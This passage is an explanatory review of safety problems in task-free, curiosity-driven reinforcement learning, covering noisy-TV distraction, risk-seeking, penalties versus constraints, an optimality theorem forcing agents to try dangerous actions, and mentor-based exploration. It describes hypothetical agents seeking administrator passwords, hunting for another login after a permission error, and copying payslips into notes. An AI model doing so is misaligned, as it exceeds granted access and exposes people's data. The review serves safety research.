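Expert demonstrations don't suit task-free exploration well, because an expert can only demonstrate how to do a particular task well. The agent may also act too often and too quickly for a person to check each action, in which case it has to judge for itself which ones are risky.

### Getting stuck on noise

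In the noisy-TV problem, named after television static, an agent rewarded for surprise gets stuck on something it can't learn to predict.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze with nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. When its only reward was a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the agent never found it. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. Their task may have drawn them away from the TV, and an agent with only curiosity would not have had that reason to leave.

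The source of noise can be much less obvious than a television. In Burda and colleagues' work on the game Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. Its average final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation, which rewards failure to predict the output of a fixed random network. Both agents also received the game score as a reward.

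Later evidence suggests that random network distillation is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, although OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, which announced the method in 2018, called it immune. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a test in a four-room maze where one room's observations included an extra number, drawn at random from 0 to 11 at every step. Agents using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as agents using a goal-directed method. The noise also lowered their success at reaching the goal by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agents.

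Random network distillation soon stops rewarding a coin toss because both outcomes become familiar. But a room with twelve random values has twelve versions of every position, and a television with endless pictures always has new ones to show. In the accounting software, the button that emails every supplier could have the same effect as the television. If the suppliers' replies appear on the screen, each press brings new text, so the reward doesn't fade as it would if the screen showed only "Done".

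*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the problem as still open and proposes rewarding learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions, so that static earns no reward. *CIG* (2026) uses tests in which the agent triggers the noise itself. In one maze, it can keep changing the colours of the walls without moving. The attraction to noise has the most experimental support of these mechanisms, but the experiments measured wasted time, and it is an inference that the attraction would cause damage outside a game.

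### Seeking out danger

Dangerous places can also stay novel for a long time. Burda and colleagues frequently saw their agents "dancing with skulls" in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game. They tentatively suggest that dangerous states are difficult to reach, so the agent has little experience of them and the novelty bonus stays high. In a plot of the bonus over one episode, they marked four spikes where the agent lost a life and eight where it narrowly escaped an enemy.

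This was an informal observation, without counts or a controlled comparison. Forbes and colleagues later described it as risk-seeking by agents that had exhausted the easy intrinsic rewards, but according to the original paper, the agents had run out of game score they could reliably get. An agent without a task might start taking such risks sooner, because no score competes with the bonus, though the observation doesn't show this.

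For agents that have a task, Forbes and colleagues rewrite the intrinsic reward so that it can speed up learning without changing which policies are best at the task. Without a task reward, every policy would count as equally good, so the rewritten reward would give the agent no lasting reason to explore.

### Avoiding danger only because restarting is dull

Burda and colleagues found in experiments that their curious agents learned to avoid dying. Their interpretation is that dying sent the agents back to a familiar starting point, where there was little new to see. In Breakout, for example, the remaining pattern of bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the agent knocks bricks out. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

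The agent's caution about its own death may not be a complete accident. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a theoretical result that most possible reward functions would give an optimal Pac-Man player a reason to stay alive.

But this protects only the agent, not the customer database. And it protects the agent less if restarting is interesting, for example because someone restores the software with different data each time. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, conclude that curiosity can't ensure safety. They also speculate that a superintelligent system might harm people just to understand them better.

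### Nothing to infer permission from

Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer wanted the robot to move the box and use common sense, but rewarded only moving the box. Adding a penalty for knocking over the vase protects the vase, but the robot may still damage a wall or short out a socket. An agent without a task has even less information, because it has no goal to help it infer what it should leave alone. This explanation is based on argument rather than experiments.

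Some intrinsic rewards make the problem worse by encouraging the agent to seek control. *Empowerment* measures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about its future state. Amodei and colleagues explain that an agent locked in a small room has little empowerment but would have more with a key. An agent that maximises empowerment may therefore pick up keys or, in accounting software, obtain an administrator's password. But penalising empowerment doesn't reliably limit harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not.

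### No natural point at which to stop

Without a task to give it a reason to finish, a curious agent may do better by never finishing. The Pong rallies that broke the emulator are one example. OpenAI also reports that even against the game's built-in opponent, the curious agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. These experiments are evidence that such agents keep going, but not that they cause harm by doing so.

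The link to harm comes from probability. If each action has an independent chance $p$ of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in $n$ actions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n .$$

If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 1% after 100 actions, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. A real agent's risk per action won't stay constant. It may fall as the agent learns, or rise if the agent tries the safe actions first and has only the dangerous ones left.

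### Sensitive data picked up along the way

An agent that explores accounting software will open payslips and customers' bank details, because it doesn't yet know which records its job will need. It may copy them into the notes it keeps for later tasks. A read-only rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent only needs to read the records to copy them into its notes. Deleting the notes afterwards helps only if nobody has used or copied them.

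This mechanism is supported only by argument, since the curiosity experiments used games, mazes and simulated robots, which contain no personal data. The method still makes the problem likely, because an agent that must prepare for any possible task has a reason to record everything, including payroll data that an agent correcting one invoice could ignore.

### The case for having no goal

In one respect, an agent without a goal should be safer. If a permission error stops an agent that has been told to correct an invoice, the agent has a reason to look for another login, because it can succeed only by getting past the error. An exploring agent can try another menu, because no part of the software matters more than the rest. Similarly, in Amodei and colleagues' example, a robot moving a box knocks over a vase only because the vase is between the box and its destination.

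This argument is correct but incomplete, because an intrinsic reward can take the place of a goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the interesting rooms are behind locked doors. Burda and colleagues' agents fetched keys and opened doors even in runs where they received no game score. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) reports a similar result for an agent that learned one skill after another without the game's reward. For one skill, the agent earned a reward for being on a ladder only after it had killed a skull, and it learned to kill the skull. After a few hundred skills, the agent was working towards the fourth room.

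These agents were poor at getting past complicated obstacles. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and a player who wants to open the last two doors must save keys by leaving easier doors shut. Burda and colleagues' agent rarely stumbled on this strategy. The advantage of having no goal is therefore probably greatest for an agent that has only been told to look around and gets no reward for discoveries. Training an agent for coverage would reduce that advantage.

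### Putting danger into the reward

The simplest remedy is to penalize the agent for harm, as when a self-driving car receives a penalty for each collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that even a penalty of 100 doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid harm. Suppose an exploring agent receives a reward of 1 for each new screen and a penalty of 100 for deleting the customer database. If the deletion leads to 150 new screens of error messages and recovery tools, the agent still gains a net reward of 50.

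An agent can also forget a hazard it has learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action with a neural network. The network usually trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent learns to avoid a hazard, examples of it drop out of the store. Because the network no longer trains on them, its estimates drift and the agent returns to the hazard. Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem, because the hazards become a tiny fraction of the data.

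One example is a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus some random noise. Higher positions give more reward, but going past either end is fatal. The standard agent quickly learned to stay safe, but with more training it began always moving right and fell off.

*Intrinsic fear* adds a second network, the fear model, which learns to recognise danger:

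1. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the agent saves the last few states before it in a danger store that it never empties. Earlier states go into a safe store.
2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from both stores and estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will soon lead to a catastrophe.
3. The agent subtracts this probability, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the value that it learns for an action.

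The main network then trains towards

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $Q(s_{t+1}, a')$ is the estimated future reward of taking action $a'$ next. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40 and the reward was at most 1 per step. A state with a 50% chance of disaster therefore lost 20 points, as much as the agent could earn in 20 steps.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. But the warning has to come early enough for the agent to recover. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a fear model trained on only the last few moves sometimes raised the alarm too late, so the researchers extended the window to 20 moves. The agent scored more in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. It also died less in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues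 suggest that it may have been trading lives for points in Seaquest, which is the weakness of penalties in general.

All of these agents had tasks, and the method fits task-free exploration less well. The agent has to experience catastrophes before it can learn to fear them. Lipton and colleagues also prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, fear lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability that the best policy enters the danger zone. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.04. But if novelty is the reward and danger is novel, the best policy may enter the danger zone often, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

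### A robot hand that learned to touch gently

One experiment did measure harm during task-free exploration. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated five-fingered robot hand with touch sensors and a single block. They defined an impact as the increase in force from one time step to the next,

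$$m_t = \max(0,\ f_{t+1} - f_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the force at step $t$. Their penalty for each sensor grows faster than the impact itself:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{m}{1 + e^{-2(m - 2)}} .$$

The penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton and about 4.99 for 5 newtons, so the hand can touch things lightly with almost no penalty.

Excluding runs in which the hand touched nothing, the hardest impact in each run was typically between 5 and 15 newtons with curiosity alone, and between 0 and 5 with the penalty added. The penalty's effect also depended on the type of curiosity. When the hand was rewarded for surprising movements, the penalty made it explore unusual poses and touch little. When it was rewarded for errors in predicting the penalty, mainly where the penalty was small, it touched the block more gently.

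The researchers then gave the hand the task of pressing the block with more than 5 newtons. With the penalty but no curiosity, the hand learned to avoid all contact, because it was penalized before it ever earned the reward. With curiosity about the penalty, it learned as quickly as a hand with no penalty. Tests on a real hand gave similar results, but those tests also included a task.

The study shows that a penalty can make task-free exploration gentler without stopping it. The study had an unusual advantage because sensors measured the harm directly. Accounting software, for example, has no sensor for how much an email has upset a supplier. The penalty also lowered the force without capping it. In a later test, the researchers used a fragile block that broke at impacts above 3 newtons, well within the 0 to 5 range.

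### What recent work finds about penalties

Two newer studies, both of agents that had tasks, describe the same difficulty. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, warn that heavy penalties for early mistakes can trap agents in overcautious behaviour. They instead give the agent learned information about how safe each state is, and report better task performance with fewer violations during training. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a penalty that adapts to the safety cost, because reward alone may not deter unsafe actions and too strong a deterrent stops the agent from reaching its goal.

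Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study exploration without any task reward. Their agent spreads its time evenly over states and actions and pays a penalty only when its safety cost exceeds a limit. For an average cost $C$ and a limit $d$, it minimises

$$-H + \beta\left[\max(0,\ C - d)\right]^2,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its visits to states and actions and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. They prove that training can bring the final policy close to the best possible entropy while it exceeds the limit by no more than a small chosen amount. An earlier method guaranteed this only on average over training, so that a very safe policy could cancel out a dangerous one.

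The small excess is hard to remove. With $\beta = 10$, exceeding the limit by 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.1, which the agent may accept for more entropy. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind generally match the real constraint exactly only as $\beta$ goes to infinity, but large values make training unstable and the agent overcautious.

### Why many researchers prefer a separate constraint

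Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice for requirements that aren't negotiable. One of their examples shows that sometimes *no* penalty gives the right answer. Let $x$, between 0 and $\pi/2$, be how boldly an agent explores. Let $\cos x$ be the amount it leaves unexplored and $\sin x$ the harm it does. (The interpretation is added here, but the functions are theirs.) If harm must not exceed 0.5, the best choice is $x = \pi/6$. With a penalty of strength $c$, the agent minimises

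$$\cos x + c \sin x .$$

If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the agent explores everything and does twice the permitted harm. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, where it does nothing. No value of $c$ puts the minimum at the correct answer, $\pi/6$. An algorithm that adjusts $c$ throughout training can find that answer, although here it also had to damp the adjustments.

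Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven to find an acceptable penalty in an example about shrinking a neural network to half its size. For an agent exploring a live system, each extra run is another chance to do damage. They also argue that explicit limits improve accountability. For example, raising a limit from one deleted record to five is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences that aren't strict requirements, and that a model that meets a constraint in training may violate it on new data. Their criticism doesn't apply to penalties like Wolf and colleagues', which keep an explicit limit.

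Huang and colleagues argue for penalties instead of a limit on total force, because a designer setting a limit must know in advance how much force the task needs, and a limit set too low makes the task impossible. This objection is weaker before a task exists, because an agent that explores too little has not yet failed a task.

Curiosity also makes penalties harder to set, because its rewards shrink as the agent learns. A fixed penalty that is reasonable at first may later stop all exploration. Burda and colleagues keep the curiosity reward on a steady scale by dividing it by a running measure of its variation. With that adjustment, an agent facing a fixed penalty could accept the same damage for smaller and smaller discoveries. A limit on harm doesn't depend on the size of the curiosity reward.

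A safety limit that is separate from the exploration objective can also stay the same when the task arrives. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) takes its targets from an existing exploration algorithm that ignores safety, then works out how to reach them without crossing a safety threshold. Once there is a task, a designer could take the targets from it instead and keep the threshold. But someone still has to define harm, and an agent that learns what is unsafe by trial and error may exceed the limit before it learns where the limit is.

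## Can an agent try everything and stay safe?

An agent that learns only by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. An environment is *ergodic* if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1. In a maze without one-way doors, for example, an agent that takes a wrong turn loses only the time it takes to walk back. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from anything.

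The accounting software isn't ergodic, because once the suppliers have received the email, no sequence of clicks can undo that. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) remark in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that only the simplest applications satisfy assumptions like ergodicity. Other theories assume the environment resets after every episode, which also rules out permanent mistakes. Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration makes this assumption, so even the worst mistake spoils only one episode.

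*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a two-action problem much like the one in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In one environment, action A gives a reward of 1 every time, while taking action B even once leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. Whatever rule an agent follows, in at least one of the two environments its expected loss grows in proportion to how long it runs.

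### An agent that only has to do well eventually

Cohen and colleagues study agents with what looks like a more modest aim. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with distant rewards counting for less. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect after the same history. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

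$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

in every computable environment, roughly meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero only on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter introduced both notions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and another gives the same reward with probability 1/3. The strong version requires the probability of pressing the better button to approach 1, while the weak version requires only that the share of presses on the better button approach 1.

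Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy available from its current position, so past disasters don't count against it. If an agent destroys its own login, it gets no more reward, but no other policy could get any from that position either, so the agent counts as optimal.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1. A value near 1 would mean nearly maximal reward forever. The assumption still allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many.

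An event $E$ remains possible, or *accessible infinitely often*, if there is a computable plan and a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such that following the plan for $k$ steps from that situation causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, $E$ has become inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must also take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

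Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event $E$, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause $E$ or reach a point where $E$ is inaccessible. If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen is a known risk.

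The theorem also applies to harm the agent does to others. If $E$ is "every supplier receives an email", then the agent either sends the email or loses every recurring chance to send it. Disconnecting the mail server in advance removes those chances harmlessly, but the theorem rules out leaving the send button active forever and having the agent never press it.

### Why the agent has to try everything

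The proof assumes that the agent gives up on some plan, then constructs an environment in which giving up was a mistake:

1. Choose a one-step plan, such as pressing a particular button, and a situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the plan there exactly three times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries the plan a fourth time. After that, it pays the maximum reward forever.
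3. The agent never makes the fourth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, a fourth attempt would have a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value doesn't approach 1, so the gap between them doesn't close.
5. The second environment is computable, so an asymptotically optimal agent would have to close that gap. The agent therefore can't stop after three attempts, or after any other number. It must try the plan infinitely often.
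6. If the plan causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance that $E$ still hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans one step at a time. The chance of escape in step 6 shrinks quickly because the agent's own aim requires it to keep taking the risk. If each trial has a 1% chance of being fatal, an agent survives 100 trials with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ and 500 with probability $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$.

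### What carries over to agents without a task

The theorem is about agents that receive reward. Without reward, "heaven" in step 2 has no meaning, so the proof doesn't apply to an agent with no task. The theorem is still relevant here because of how some asymptotically optimal agents explore.

Two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues review explore to change their beliefs. BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which considers expeditions of different lengths and is more likely to start those it expects to yield more information. Both base their exploration on *knowledge-seeking agents*, whose only aim is to explore. Orseau proposed the original version, an idealised form of task-free exploration, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking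 Agents*. Its goal is to explore its whole world instead of maximising an arbitrary reward.

The usual measure of learning is information gain, whose expected value Sekar and colleagues' agent estimated. If $w(\nu)$ is the probability that the agent gave to environment $\nu$ before an observation, and $w'(\nu)$ is the probability afterwards, the gain in bits is

$$\sum_{\nu} w'(\nu) \log_2 \frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)} .$$

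Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a button opens a preview and thinks there is a 1% chance it emails every supplier. The agent would gain about 0.014 bits of information from seeing the preview and 6.6 bits from discovering the email, so the expected gain from pressing the button is about 0.08 bits. That is very little while the agent still has menus to open. But once it has learned the rest of the software, this button may be the most informative thing left to try.

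*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that a knowledge-seeking agent gets distracted by noise if it seeks entropy, much like a curious agent in front of a television. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show that an agent that seeks information gain ignores noise and also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is a reason to doubt that the theorem transfers directly. An agent that seeks only to learn has a reason to avoid its own destruction, since it would presumably learn nothing afterwards, but it has no such reason to protect the suppliers, whose angry replies would be new information.

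Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration is a closer parallel. In both cases, the agent cannot safely ignore anything, because the guarantee covers every possibility. Jin and colleagues' agent can finish in a finite number of episodes, but only because each episode starts afresh.

### How much does the theorem prove about real agents?

The theorem sets no deadline, and an agent can try something infinitely often while still trying it very rarely. Suppose an agent presses a dangerous button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no upper limit, so the agent never stops for good, but on average it presses the button only about 14 times in the first million steps. If each press has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has an 87% chance of surviving those million steps, and its chance of survival takes nearly $10^{30}$ steps to fall to one half. An agent that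 seeks novelty may press far more often than this, but the theorem doesn't specify a rate. The risk in a single day of exploring accounting software therefore depends on how often the agent actually tries dangerous actions.

The theorem also requires an agent to succeed in every computable environment, including ones where pressing the same button a fourth time brings paradise. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people don't need to explore so exhaustively because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that an agent with more realistic uncertainty must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction. Kosoy's example supports this reply, because no learner can succeed in both of its two ordinary environments. Prior knowledge helps only if it lets the agent tell the dangerous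 action from the safe one.

A designer could also settle for less than asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its own beliefs and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the cost. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. A safe one always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent gives a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that it has already come. Each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the uncertain action once at the start, then going back to the safe one if it fails, is worth

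$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 from always playing safe. If the action fails at step 100, however, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it will never pay. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

This seems sensible, but its safety depends on the agent's initial beliefs. In the forum discussion, Cohen notes that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of initial beliefs, so Bayes-optimality alone doesn't ensure the right balance between learning and safety. An agent that wrongly believes a button is harmless will press it if it expects to benefit.

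*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an alternative agent, which has ordinary probabilities for how often each option gives a reward but none for whether the world is safe or risky. This makes the agent cautious, but when the chance of a risky world was only 1%, it lost substantially more reward than ordinary Bayesian agents did.

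### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' own answer is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor can be a person or a trusted program and doesn't have to be especially good at the task. Mentee starts with beliefs about the environment and about how the mentor behaves, and at each step it does the following:

1. It estimates how much it would learn from handing control to the mentor for one step, two steps and so on.
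2. It turns these estimates into a probability $\beta$ of asking the mentor.
3. If it asks, the mentor chooses the action, and Mentee learns from both the choice and the result.
4. If it doesn't ask, it takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward.

The probability of asking is

$$\beta = \sum_{m} \sum_{k} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m} V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\right\},$$

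where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, from the next $m$ steps of mentoring, and $k$ runs from 0 to $m-1$ as far as the history allows. Including these earlier estimates makes Mentee likely to complete a long stretch of mentoring once it has begun. The weights add up to at most 1, and $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks. With $\eta = 0.1$, a stretch receives its full weight when it promises 10 bits per step.

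With probability 1, Mentee's probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. This is because Mentee begins with finite uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount, it would eventually learn more than there was to know. The proof assumes that the possibilities Mentee considers include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee gives very little weight to rewards far enough in the future.

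The guarantees don't make Mentee safe overall. Exploration is only as safe as the mentor who does it, and Mentee can still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Cohen and colleagues say that if a mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up, it is better to let the agent act and have the mentor block those actions. Mentee is for environments where a mentor would never take some dangerous series of actions but might not recognise it as dangerous.

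The experiment placed Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, while asking for help on only about 7% of steps. The test was small and the mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps, but it shows that a mentor who doesn't know how to do a task can still be useful if it knows what to avoid.

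All of these agents had a reward to pursue, and Mentee depends on having one. It can ask the mentor less and less often because it can pursue the reward the rest of the time. Before a task arrives, it has no reward, so the mentor would have to do all of the useful exploring. Mentee would also learn only about what the mentor does. For example, if the mentor were an accountant who never opened the tax module, Mentee would learn nothing about that module.

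### When is it safe to stop asking?

Kosoy's agent also asks an adviser, but it treats the adviser's behaviour as evidence of what is safe. It has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and it takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and always has some chance of choosing the best action. Under these assumptions, if the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the number of requests grows only about tenfold and the total loss about a thousandfold, so the loss per step shrinks. The main restriction is that the list must be finite and contain the true hypothesis.

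In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. They prove that in the worst case, if the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks toward zero, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would.

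The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent has asked about very few of the sections. It guesses wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, which the construction allows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.5}$, or 4 in a million.

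To get a positive result, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. They also assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\mu(s, a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

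for some constant $L$. The agent follows what it has learned when the situation is close to one where the mentor chose the same action, and asks otherwise. As the planned number of decisions grows, both the share of decisions on which it asks and the total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with permanent consequences and no resets. The bound on requests for help grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests if $n = 1$ and 530,000 if $n = 10$. A screenshot of accounting software contains far more than ten numbers, so the bound would allow an agent working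 from screenshots to ask at almost every step.

The researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes the agent sees the full state and can measure exactly how similar two situations are. In the accounting software, "Preview email" and "Send email" may look almost identical on screen. A good measure of similarity would put them far apart, but an agent new to the software may not know how different they are.

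*Learning When Not to Learn* removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing instead. The agent has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each new situation it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining is always safe but teaches it nothing. If the harm from acting can grow only gradually as situations become less familiar, the agent can learn by acting in situations familiar enough to limit the damage. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely find out whether acting would help, so the agent can avoid the risk only by always abstaining. An agent that has just started using unfamiliar software may be in this position, unless someone gives it a policy already known to be safe there.

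## What does a safety limit cost when a safe fallback is known?

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't guarantee that it will stay within a safety limit, because even its first action may break the limit. In their work on safe reward-free exploration, Huang and colleagues therefore give the agent a baseline policy already known to be safe. Many systems have one. Self-driving cars, for example, have cautious rule-based controllers, and mobile network operators have expert-designed procedures. In the accounting software, the baseline could be a script that opens and closes a fixed list of reports.

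The agent learns little by following the baseline, because if it only opens the same reports, it can't plan for a task that involves anything else. It has to explore beyond the baseline without breaking the limit. The limit may also change when the task arrives. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, SWEET, handles both problems for an agent that explores without a task or a reward.

### From one safe policy to many

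The agent doesn't know the reward, but it knows the cost function, which measures how harmful each action is in each state. The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1. With high probability, every policy the agent runs must have an expected cost of at most $d$. The baseline must have an expected cost of at most $d - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a known slack.

For any policy $\pi$, let $\hat{C}(\pi)$ be the expected cost that the agent estimates from its data, and let $U(\pi)$ be a bound on how wrong the estimate could be. SWEET then works as follows:

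1. The agent runs its current policy, which at first is the baseline. In some versions it also takes random actions at a few steps, which can raise the expected cost by at most an allowance $a$.
2. It updates its estimates of what each action does.
3. It recalculates the error bounds. If it can count the states, actions that it has rarely tried contribute most to the error.
4. It tests the baseline. If $\hat{C}(\pi^0) + U(\pi^0) \ge d - a - m$, where $\pi^0$ is the baseline and $m$ is an extra margin, the agent doesn't yet know enough and may run only the baseline.
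5. Otherwise, it may run any policy for which $\hat{C}(\pi) + U(\pi) \le d - a$.
6. Among the policies it may run, it picks the one with the largest $U(\pi)$, because that is the one it knows least about.
7. If the baseline has passed its test and even this largest error is below a set threshold, the agent stops exploring. If not, it returns to step 1.

Suppose the limit is 0.10, the allowance for random actions is 0.01 and the extra margin is 0.02. The agent must then run only the baseline until the baseline's estimated cost plus error is below 0.07. Early on, the estimated cost is 0.04 and the error is 0.05, a total of 0.09, so the agent runs only the baseline. Repeating the baseline shrinks the error. When the error reaches 0.02, the total is 0.06 and the agent may run any policy whose estimated cost plus error is at most 0.09.

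A policy with an estimated cost of 0.05 and an error of 0.03 now qualifies. One with a lower estimated cost of 0.01 but an error of 0.10 doesn't. The true expected cost of a policy that qualifies is at most 0.09, and the random actions add at most 0.01, so the agent stays within the limit. During the first phase, safety depends on the baseline alone. The algorithm requires $\kappa > a + m$, so in this example someone has to know in advance that the baseline's true cost is below 0.07.

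When the task arrives, the agent receives a reward function, a new cost function and a new limit. Without exploring further, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose new cost plus error is within the new limit.

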